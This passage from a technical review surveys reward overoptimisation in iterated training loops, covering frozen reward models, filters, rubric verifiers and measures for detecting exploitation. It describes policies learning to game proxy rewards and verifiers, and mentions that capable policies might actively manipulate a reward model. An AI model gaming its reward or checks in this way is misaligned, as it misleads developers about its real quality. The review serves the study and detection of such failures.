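gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy, σ is the spread of the gold scores, and p is the share of possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit. The paper recommends letting K grow only as fast as log M.

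The part of the limit that depends on M assumes that nobody used information about the gold scores to choose which pairs to compare. Collecting pairs from a policy that has already improved breaks this assumption, because the earlier labels shaped what that policy writes. The proof therefore shows how little can be gained by collecting more of the same data, but it doesn't cover fresh data from the improved policy.

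In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), best-of-n selection overoptimised more when the proxy's labels were noisy or few. In some runs the gold score fell from the start, so selecting from even a handful of responses can lower it.

### Repeated selection with a frozen reward model

A filtering loop usually selects from a few responses per prompt, but repeats the selection every round. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this compounds. If a policy already produces best-of-N responses, picking the best of N of them is equivalent to picking the best of N² responses from the original policy. After M rounds with the same reward model, the result is equivalent to best-of-N^M.

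So a loop with a frozen reward model moves along the curve of Gao and colleagues if fine-tuning reproduces the selected responses exactly. The table uses best-of-four selection and the same invented coefficients as before.

| Rounds | Equivalent n | Divergence from the starting policy (nats) | Rise in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
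| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 0.65 |

After eight rounds of keeping the best of four, the policy has been optimized against the proxy slightly further than in the largest experiment of Gao and colleagues, although each round's selection seems mild. The proxy's score rises in every round. The table's values are extrapolated from two results, and imperfect fine-tuning would change the timing.

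*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measures something similar with a verifier that either accepts or rejects each response. It trains policies for 20 rounds with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Wrong responses made up 56 per cent of the accepted ones at the start and 98 per cent at the end. Results moved in the same direction for all five random seeds, and each run needed only 320 sampled responses.

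However, about 39 per cent of these policies' initial responses were wrong but accepted, compared with about 7 per cent in the three-class example. The experiment therefore shows how quickly an exploit can take over when it is already common, but not how long it would stay rare if it started that way.

### What retraining should add

Gao and colleagues also work out what should happen if the loop replaces the reward model at regular intervals. Suppose that k reward models in turn each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, that these distances add up to d, and that α and β are the same for each new model. Reinforcement learning then ends with a gold score that is higher by

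β · d · log k

than with a single reward model. Going from one reward model to two adds 0.69 · βd, a third adds 0.41 · βd and a fourth 0.29 · βd, so the returns diminish even if every new model is as good as the first.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in the gold score to responses unlike the proxy's training data, so in their account the gain depends on β. New data from the current policy can address that problem, but it doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise in the proxy's scores, which lowers α from the beginning. They left testing these assumptions to later work.

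### Retraining in every round

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) runs such a loop for four rounds. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a 7-billion-parameter gold model again replaces the humans. The set-up follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and uses instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback.

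The policy has 410 million parameters and starts from a supervised model fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the pairs. A new proxy with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) learns from the labels. The policy then trains against this proxy for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

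#### Which rounds' data to use

Wolf and colleagues compared ways of choosing the proxy's training data by restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round and using only the newest proxy. In round 1, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model, and it ended below zero. By round 4, the gold score stayed positive at those distances, whichever way the proxy's training data was chosen.

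This was true even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons. Those runs used as many labels as round 1 and restarted from the same policy, so extra labels can't explain the improvement. The responses came from a more recent policy, so this is the study's clearest evidence for fresh data, although this configuration had only four seeds.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By round 4 the pool held 4,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues also tried sampling from every round while keeping the total fixed, which did only slightly better than using the latest data. Most of the pool's advantage seems to come from its size rather than its mixture of old and new responses. A single round with 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model would help separate the effects of size and mixture, but they don't report one. Pooling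 also makes training the proxy take longer in every round.

#### Whether to keep the old reward models

A loop can combine the reward models from different rounds instead of pooling their data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, neither kind of averaging clearly beat the newest proxy alone, and the methods were hard to tell apart up to about 50 nats.

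With the larger proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by round 4 they performed almost as well as pooling the data. But both methods have to run every earlier proxy throughout the policy's training, so developers who have kept their labelled data have little reason to prefer them.

#### Where to restart the policy

Each round can start from the supervised model, the latest policy, or weights between the previous round's starting and final weights. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice.

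Continuing from the latest policy did worst. The policy overoptimised again in round 2, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's responses becoming less varied. A new reward model can stop rewarding an exploit, but that helps little if the policy hardly writes anything else.

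The intermediate starting point led to steady improvement, more so with the larger proxies, but couldn't rescue the seeds that had overoptimised badly.

Continuing from the latest policy is closest to what Gao and colleagues assumed, but the result doesn't refute their formula. They divide a fixed distance among the reward models, so the policy covers only part of it with each one. Wolf and colleagues instead trained for the full 6,000 steps every time, and by the end of round 1 the policy was already well past its peak. A loop that continues from its latest policy needs a new reward model before the gold score falls. Restarting makes the timing less critical, but it also discards what the policy had learned correctly.

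With pooled data and restarts, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of the two scores moved apart again at large divergences, but this was only partly visible in the averages.

### Retraining without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to bring a reward model up to date with the labels it already has. They give each old pair of responses a weight,

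w = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) / (π₁(y₁ | x) · π₁(y₂ | x)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the supervised model that wrote the pair. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write then count for more. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time, according to the gold model. Retraining the reward model once raised this to 71.4 per cent, and retraining it twice to 73.6.

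Reweighting probably explains little of this gain. The method also changes the drift penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the supervised model. In a separate comparison with one seed, PPO reached 59.6 per cent. Changing only the penalty raised that to 67.5, while the full method reached 68.6 with one retraining and 71.7 with two. To keep training stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01, so the retrained reward model learned from almost unweighted data.

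Reweighting also can't add labels for kinds of responses missing from the old data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, and reports faster training and a higher true reward than with a frozen reward model.

### From PPO to filtering and fine-tuning

Fresh labels should also help in loops that filter and fine-tune, since the true score rises and then falls under best-of-n selection as it does under PPO. Pooling labels across rounds should help too. If the filter is a verifier, a solution's correctness doesn't change between rounds, so a label from round 1 is still usable in round 4.

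The 200 nats at which the first round collapsed can't be used to predict when a filtering loop will fail, because PPO diverges far more than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, as Gao and colleagues found. In the table above, eight rounds of best-of-four selection reach only 10 nats. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy's score, which suggests checking fresh labels as the filter's score rises instead of setting a limit on divergence.

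Restarting may protect a filtering loop less than it protects a PPO loop. In the PPO loop, the restarted policy trains on its own new responses, never on its predecessor's. ReST-EM also restarts, but it trains on the latest policy's solutions, so the restarted model relearns any exploit that passed the filter. To get the full benefit of a restart, the loop would have to apply the retrained filter to those solutions before training on them.

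A filtering loop is also less able than PPO to unlearn an exploit. PPO can directly lower the probability of a response that scores worse than expected. If a retrained filter rejects every sampled solution to a problem, the loop has no solutions to that problem to train on, so a policy that continues from its latest weights may keep the exploit.

The effect of the models' small size is harder to assess. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. This gives some reason to expect similar curves for other policies, though the comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3. They also warn that more capable policies might actively manipulate a reward model, which could break the trends.

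The gold model probably makes retraining look easier than it is. It labels every new batch cheaply and by one consistent standard, which human labellers can't do. It is also a neural network trained for much the same purpose as the proxy, so the two may make the same mistakes. If both overrate a bad response, the simulation counts it as good. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and evaluation, and their method still beat PPO, by 70.4 to 57.0 per cent, but the judge was again a language model.

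## Measurements in loops that keep a frozen reward model

There is no gold model outside simulations, so Gulcehre and colleagues asked people to rate the translations their ReST loop produced.

### Translation scores and human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues used Metric X as their reward model. It scores a translation using only the source sentence and the translation itself, while many other metrics compare the translation with a human reference. Metric X can therefore rate a translation above the reference, but they warn that the lack of a reference also makes it easier to exploit. They first tested it on hand-made cases, such as rearranged and repeated sentences. It did well overall, but repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score regardless of the translation's quality.

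The table shows the average reward on held-out sentences from IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset. The policy was a very small translation model, and each Grow step sampled 100 translations per source sentence. The thresholds rose to 0.99, and runs with fewer Improve steps skipped the lowest ones.

| Training | Average reward (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
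| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO, with a similar amount of data to one Grow step | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added only one point, so nearly all the gain came from selection by Metric X. The second Grow step added another 5.3 points here, but only 0.8 on an in-house English-to-Chinese dataset.

The policy had not seen these sentences in training, which rules out memorisation but not exploitation of the reward model, because the same model filtered the training data, selected which checkpoint to keep after each Improve step, and produced the test scores. In one experiment, Metric X selected the best of 200 translations from a policy that had been through three Improve steps. The average score reached the top of the scale, above that of the human reference translations, so the score could not distinguish further improvement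 from further exploitation.

Gulcehre and colleagues had one easy check in BLEU, a metric that counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with the reference. When PPO trained against Metric X, its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, which they read as a possible sign of exploitation. ReST's BLEU score didn't change, but that is only partly reassuring because BLEU didn't reflect the improvement in ReST's Metric X score either. They also tried BLEU and BLEURT, a trained metric, as rewards. PPO quickly learned to exploit both, producing poor translations with high scores. ReST also raised both scores.

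The human raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST variant, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the supervised model, but the raters ranked the variants in a different order from Metric X. One Grow step was the best choice by the human scores, although the reward kept rising with a second. This divergence matches the definition of overoptimisation, and it appeared by the second round of sampling. One variant that did well with the raters used a different training objective that penalised drift from the supervised model.

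Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the policy's drift, but their appendix suggests a second cause. Among translations that people rated 3 or lower, Metric X scores varied widely for both the supervised model and ReST. The researchers suspect that Metric X was trained mostly on good translations and so had little basis for scoring bad ones. If so, part of the problem existed before the first round, and a high threshold would let through bad translations that happened to score high.

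They suggest retraining the reward model to address both problems, and call it essential for dealing with overfitting to that model when a loop needs several Grow steps. They didn't test retraining, so their results show a frozen filter diverging from human judgement, but not how much of the gap retraining would have closed.

### Nine rounds with a frozen process reward model

Human ratings are too expensive to collect in every round, but an answer key can partly replace them on mathematics problems. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used one to track both the policy and its filter through nine rounds of training Mistral-7B on MATH. In each round, the policy generated 32 solutions to each of 11,500 problems, then trained for 500 steps on the solutions the filter accepted, starting from its latest weights.

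One version of the loop accepted every solution with the right answer. The other added a process reward model, which had learned from 15 solutions per problem by the starting policy. To label a step in one of these solutions, a second model completed the solution from that point eight times, and the label depended on whether the attempts reached the right answer. The reward model then stayed frozen for all nine rounds. It contributed to a combined score,

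r = 1[right answer] + r_prm,

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and r_prm is the score of the solution's weakest step on a scale from −1 to 1. The filter accepted solutions with r above 0.

Taken literally, this rule is more lenient than checking answers against the key. A solution with the right answer passes unless its weakest step has the lowest possible score, and a solution with a wrong answer still passes if its weakest step scores above zero.

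Zeng and colleagues defined two measures:

- **Pass@K-S** is the share of problems for which at least S of K sampled solutions are correct and different from one another. It measures what the policy can supply. With S = 1 it is the usual Pass@K.
- **Reward@K-S** is the share of problems for which the S highest-scoring solutions out of K are all correct. It measures how well the filter picks among them.

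Suppose the policy writes 32 solutions to Beth's cookie problem and five different ones are correct. The problem then counts towards Pass@32-4, but it doesn't count towards Reward@32-4 if the filter gives its third-highest score to a wrong solution.

#### What happened to the policy

Accuracy with greedy decoding rose quickly at first, then more and more slowly. With answer matching alone, the variety of equations among correct solutions fell sharply. Pass@K-S rose for a while and then declined. The process reward model largely prevented the loss of variety. Zeng and colleagues think it did so by favouring well-reasoned solutions over the most common route to the answer. The lenient rule may also have helped by admitting approaches that ended in a wrong answer.

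The next table gives percentages from their main experiments on MATH, which sampled 64 solutions per problem. B-STaR is their own method.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Pass@32 | Pass@32-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| Loop with answer key | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Loop with answer key and process reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

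The model trained in the loop with only an answer key beat ordinary fine-tuning by six points in greedy accuracy, but it had become less likely to find any correct solution in 32 attempts. It solved some problems more reliably but could no longer solve others, which also limits what it can learn in later rounds.

#### Whether the filter got worse

*B-STAR* reports in its abstract that the filter became less effective over the rounds. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy's shift away from its original distribution. The results they describe don't show this decline. Reward@K-S kept rising on MATH, which they suggest may be because the policy was training on that dataset. If so, the measure might behave differently on other datasets. They plot it for GSM8K in the appendix, but they mention no fall there and discuss only how much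 the process reward model helped. It helped more on GSM8K than on MATH, and they suspect this is because many MATH problems are too hard for a reward model of this size to judge.

A rising Reward@K-S wouldn't show that the filter was keeping up, either, because any improvement in the policy raises Reward@K-S, even with a useless filter. If a filter ranks 32 solutions at random, the top four are all correct 0.2 per cent of the time when 8 of the 32 are correct, 5 per cent when 16 are, and 30 per cent when 24 are. The score used for the ranking also appears to include the point for a right answer, which hides most of the process reward model's mistakes.

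The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the frozen reward model became worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. A better test would rank solutions by the process reward model alone and compare the result with random selection from the same solutions. Song and colleagues' relative gap makes a similar correction.

### Changing the settings around a frozen filter

B-STaR responds to the changing policy by adjusting how the loop samples and how strictly it filters. To choose the settings, Zeng and colleagues score the training data that each combination would yield. If the filter accepts n solutions to a problem, of which n′ are correct and distinct, the problem's balance score is

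min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n.

The first factor rises with the number of correct solutions and levels off at 1 when they reach a target n*. The second is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The target depends on how much training data is planned for each round, and here it was six solutions per problem. Accepting two solutions, both correct, gives a score of 2/6 · 1 = 0.33. Accepting 64 solutions, 16 of them correct, gives 1 · 16/64 = 0.25. Accepting eight solutions, six of them correct, gives 1 · 6/8 = 0.75.

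Each round then has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes solutions to 600 training problems at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied and, usually, less accurate.
2. The loop computes the average balance score for every combination of these temperatures with acceptance thresholds between −1 and 1.
3. The policy writes solutions to all the problems at the best temperature, and the filter applies the best threshold.
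4. The policy trains on the accepted solutions.

The best temperature was 0.5 in the first round, rose to 1.1 by the fifth, and stayed at or near that level. A weak policy needs a low temperature to produce correct answers, but once trained it needs more randomness to avoid repeating itself. The threshold moved from 0 to −0.1 in the second round and stayed there, so most of the adjustment was in the temperature. The average balance score rose from 0.47 to 0.68, partly because the policy was improving.

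B-STaR reached 27.8 per cent greedy accuracy on MATH, against 23.2 for the same loop with fixed settings. Adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0, and adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6. On GSM8K, B-STaR scored 53.8 per cent, against 46.8 with fixed settings. Adjusting only the temperature produced nearly all of that gain, with a score of 53.1.

Zeng and colleagues also searched a grid of fixed settings. Some beat the default, but none matched B-STaR. B-STaR settled on a temperature of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.1, but using those values from the start gave only 18.2 per cent on MATH. This is the best evidence that timing matters, because it shows that settings suited to the ninth round can work badly in the first.

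The size of the benefit is less certain. The MATH test set contains 500 problems, so the gain of 4.6 points is 23 problems, and the two partial versions differ by two. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, B-STaR scored 29.2 per cent, only one point above the best of the other methods. On programming problems, where unit tests were the filter and only the temperature could change, it solved 19.6 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the fixed loop. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) also uses measurements of the training dynamics to control the loop, but for questions about images.

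None of these adjustments changes how the process reward model ranks two solutions. If the model scores a flawed solution above a sound one, a lower threshold may admit both, but no threshold admits only the sound one unless the flawed one can be excluded using the answer key. The balance score also counts correct solutions, so it needs an answer key or something equivalent. Translation has no such key, so somebody would have to label samples in every round. Zeng and colleagues mention updating the reward model as future work.

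### Rubrics graded by a weak and a strong verifier

Open-ended questions have no single right answer to check against, so developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria written for each prompt, such as whether an answer mentions a particular side effect. A language model verifier checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when this verifier stays the same throughout training.

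They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Two runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the verifier, and two used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same. For evaluation only, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses with the same rubrics.

This is online reinforcement learning with GRPO, not a filtering loop. GRPO updates the policy after every batch and directly lowers the probability of low-scoring responses, so the number of steps before problems appear doesn't apply to filtering loops. The mechanism is still relevant to them because both kinds of training reinforce whatever a frozen verifier scores highly.

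#### The exploitation rate

To check how much of the policy's learning was real, Mahmoud and colleagues had it answer the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked for criteria that the training verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. If the verifier starts crediting 50 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 20 of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The measure is conservative because a credit that only two members reject doesn't count as exploitation.

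| | Weak verifier, medical | Weak verifier, science | Strong verifier, medical | Strong verifier, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training (%) | 82.9 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Exploitation rate (%) | from 39 to 65 | from 63 to 75 | 15 to 21, no trend | 19 to 28, no trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With the strong one, the two stayed close together. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits.

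Its error rate before training would have given little warning of this. On the starting policy's medical responses, it wrongly credited about 10 per cent of all criteria, but the denominator includes many criteria that it judged correctly and that training wouldn't change. Among the new credits that the policy was learning to earn, 39 per cent were already wrong at the first measurement.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same split on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. With the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

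More capable policies had the same problem. With the weak verifier on medical questions, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

#### What the verifiers missed

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause more than 53,000 cases in which the verifier wrongly gave credit. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the verifier credited something that the response merely implied, or that lacked a required reason or qualification. In the rest, the verifier matched too loosely, for example by accepting a response because it was on the right topic.

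These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers. The policy produced more of the kinds of exploit that were there from the start rather than finding new kinds, much like the rare exploit in the three-class example. This suggests that someone checking early responses could have found the main weaknesses before they did much damage. However, the categories are broad and language models did the sorting, so a change in the exploits within one category wouldn't show up.

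### Monitoring a frozen learned filter

In the runs with a weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, well after the panel's score had peaked, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no reason to stop.

The exploitation rate gives earlier warning. In the medical run, it was already 39 per cent while the HealthBench score was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it with three calls to expensive models for each criterion. A filtering loop could use a cheaper version, in which the policy solves the same held-out problems every round and a person checks only the solutions to problems where the filter has changed from rejecting to accepting. With 100 such checks, an estimate near 30 per cent is accurate to about 9 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish the weak verifier from the strong one but not to detect a rise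 from 15 to 21 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each question. Then they compute how probable the same policy finds these responses with and without the rubric in view. The gap is the average of

log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it,

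per token. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write unprompted what it would write if it could see the criteria.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. Responses written with the rubric in view kept a high and stable panel score under both weak verifiers, so the standard of comparison did not decline during training. The peak can be identified only after the gap has started to fall, so developers have to save earlier checkpoints to use it. In the three medical runs with the weak verifier, the checkpoint at the gap's peak scored at most 0.13 per cent below the panel's best score, while the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below it.

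The method needs criteria that fit in a prompt. A reward model such as Metric X stores its criteria in its weights, so there is no rubric to put in the policy's prompt. Each configuration also ran only once, so the close match between the two peaks needs to be replicated.

Measures of variety are even easier to collect. Counting distinct equations, as Zeng and colleagues did, requires only an answer key. The count fell in their experiments, which shows that the loop was running out of new material but not whether the accepted solutions were sound. A policy could keep its variety by finding many ways to fool the filter, or lose it by settling on one good method.

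All measures that rely on the rubric also miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 86 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model on 78 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly one point for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness.

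About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to raise the score. With a strong verifier, overall quality on the medical questions fell by 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. But even a verifier that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded longer answers with more errors, so replacing the verifier can't correct this unless the criteria change too.

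The panel also needs checking. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the strong training verifier did, scoring around 80 on a measure that gives pass and fail labels equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. But the experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies, so the panel's accuracy on the long, claim-heavy answers that training produced is unmeasured. If the panel shared the training verifier's blind spots, it would underestimate exploitation. Expert labels on a small sample of the latest policy's answers would test both the panel's accuracy and whether it shares those blind spots.

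## Measurements in loops filtered by answer keys, tests and proof checkers

An answer key has no training data that could go out of date. An answer that is correct in round 1 is still correct in round 9, whichever policy wrote the solution. But the policy may eventually solve so many of the problems that it learns nothing more from solutions filtered by the key, or it may reach more of its correct answers through unsound reasoning.

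### Problems without contrast

An exact checker separates a policy's solutions to a problem only if some are right and some are wrong. If the policy solves the problem with probability p and the loop draws n samples, the chance of getting both kinds is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample passes the check with probability p, the chance that four samples include both a pass and a fail is 88 per cent when p is one half, but only 19 per cent when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Drawing 32 samples raises the 19 per cent to 81, but takes eight times as much compute.

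GRPO updates the policy using differences in score between solutions to the same prompt, so solutions that all score the same leave the policy unchanged. In a loop that filters solutions and fine-tunes on those that pass, problems the policy never solves add nothing to the training set, and each problem it always solves adds as many solutions as the loop allows.

Both extremes are common. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the policy only ever found correct solutions to about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) measured how much the rewards varied among a policy's programs for the same prompt. The median standard deviation was zero to three decimal places, so for at least half the prompts there was practically nothing to learn from comparing the programs.

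### How many rounds helped

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 language models. On MATH, the largest model reached a test accuracy of 41.0 per cent after two rounds and 41.9 after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3 per cent, so spreading the same number of samples over three rounds raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they attributed to variation between runs.

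On APPS, a set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round. Further rounds lowered test scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly on both MATH and APPS. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted because APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. The two datasets also differ in subject and in the kind of filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Incorrect programs that pass the training tests would produce the same pattern of rising training scores and falling test scores.

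The largest gains on MATH came on problems that the base model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. If a model perfectly fitted the solutions accepted by an exact checker, its gain on each problem would be 1 − p, where p is the base model's solve rate, so the hardest problems would gain most. In practice, those problems yield few or no accepted solutions in 32 attempts. A stronger model can supply the missing solutions. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions from the largest one, it did better than when it trained on its own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

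STaR ran for much longer, typically 30 to 40 rounds on tasks such as GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The survey also reports that STaR's gains matched those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. But the loop has to start from a model that does better than chance. Zelikman and colleagues found that it could not get started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic.

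### Dropping prompts whose solutions all score alike

The loop in *ReST-RL* reselects its prompts before each round. The current policy writes 30 programs for every prompt, and each program's reward is essentially the share of tests it passes. The loop drops a prompt if the standard deviation of these rewards is below 0.05. With a pass-or-fail reward, one success in 30 would give a standard deviation of 0.18, so this threshold would remove only prompts whose programs all passed or all failed.

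The loop also makes some hard prompts easier. If the best program for a prompt scored at least 0.9, the loop adds some of that program's opening lines to the prompt, and GRPO trains the policy to continue from there. The next table compares these parts after 2,000 updates to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. APPS-500 scores are the average percentage of tests passed on 500 problems, and BigCodeBench scores are the percentage of problems solved. The GPU-hours include the sampling before training.

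| Prompts used with GRPO | APPS-500 | BigCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.0 | 41.6 | 410 |
| All, gradually moving from easy to hard | 18.9 | 41.8 | 502 |
| Without those whose programs score alike | 19.3 | 42.9 | 530 |
| All, plus partly written programs | 19.0 | 42.5 | 466 |
| Filtered, plus partly written programs | 20.7 | 44.0 | 405 |

Filtering alone added 1.3 points on both benchmarks but took 29 per cent more computing time, which ordinary GRPO could have used for further updates. In a separate test after 1,000 steps, the full method scored 13.9 on APPS with a threshold of 0 (which keeps every prompt), 14.0 with the usual 0.05, and 13.3 with a stricter 0.2. So the filter may add little once the partly written programs are in use, and a strict one can remove useful prompts.

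The case for choosing prompts afresh is stronger over two full rounds. For the four models in the main comparison, the second round of the full method raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.8 to 5.1 points. With GRPO on all prompts, the second round changed the average by between −0.7 and 2.4 points. Zhoubian and colleagues also ran a close relative of ReST-EM that trains on pairs of better and worse programs, and its second round never changed the average by more than 0.3 points. For Qwen3-8B they added DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough prompts with mixed results. DAPO finished at 59.7 per cent, against 59.0 for GRPO and 65.5 for the full method, so skipping prompts without mixed results explains only a small part of the full method's advantage.

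*ReST-RL* treats prompts that the policy always solves and prompts that it never solves alike. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing each kind separately. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with Reinforce, a simple reinforcement learning method, using four solutions per prompt and a reward of 1 or −1. Removing the prompts with only wrong solutions raised training reward the most, while removing those with only right solutions helped little. Removing both kinds gave a slightly better reward and kept the policy's outputs more varied.

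The paper reports these comparisons as training curves, but its final accuracies give a rough idea of the size of the differences. Plain Reinforce averaged 23.4 per cent on three benchmarks, while GRPO, which automatically ignores both kinds of prompt, averaged 29.4. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, the difference was only one point, 52.9 against 53.9.

Prompts with only wrong solutions do less harm in a filtering loop than in Reinforce. When all four sampled solutions are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of each without any example of a better one, and Xiong and colleagues think that such updates misdirect the policy. A loop that trains only on accepted solutions skips the prompt, wasting just the compute used for sampling.

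The filtering loop in their study, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), hit a different limit. An improved version, RAFT++, learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. It finished at 52.5 per cent with the Qwen model and 27.5 per cent with Llama, behind GRPO with both. Allowing larger increases in a token's probability at each update kept the Llama policy's outputs more varied and improved its later results. A loop can therefore stall because the policy has stopped exploring, even if it could still learn from the problems.

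### Searching for solutions to unsolved problems

Dropping the problems that a policy never solves saves computing time, but the policy never learns to solve them. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on these problems instead. Its policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and more of the same training was improving it little.

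The loop keeps a problem if the policy's success rate over four samples is below 25 per cent, which means that all four were wrong. At the start, 13,658 of about 103,000 problems met this condition. For each one, the loop runs a tree search in which the policy writes eight possible next steps at a time, each up to 256 tokens long, and the search continues from the most promising point anywhere in the tree. If a path ends in the right answer, the loop can save that solution for reuse in later rounds. If none does, training penalises the wrong solution in which the policy was most confident. After each round, the policy retries the remaining problems, and the loop drops those the policy now solves.

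| Round | Problems with a saved solution | Problems without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13,658 | 13,658 |
| 2 | 765 | 12,893 | 13,658 |
| 3 | 1,452 | 9,423 | 10,875 |
| 4 | 2,243 | 7,423 | 9,666 |
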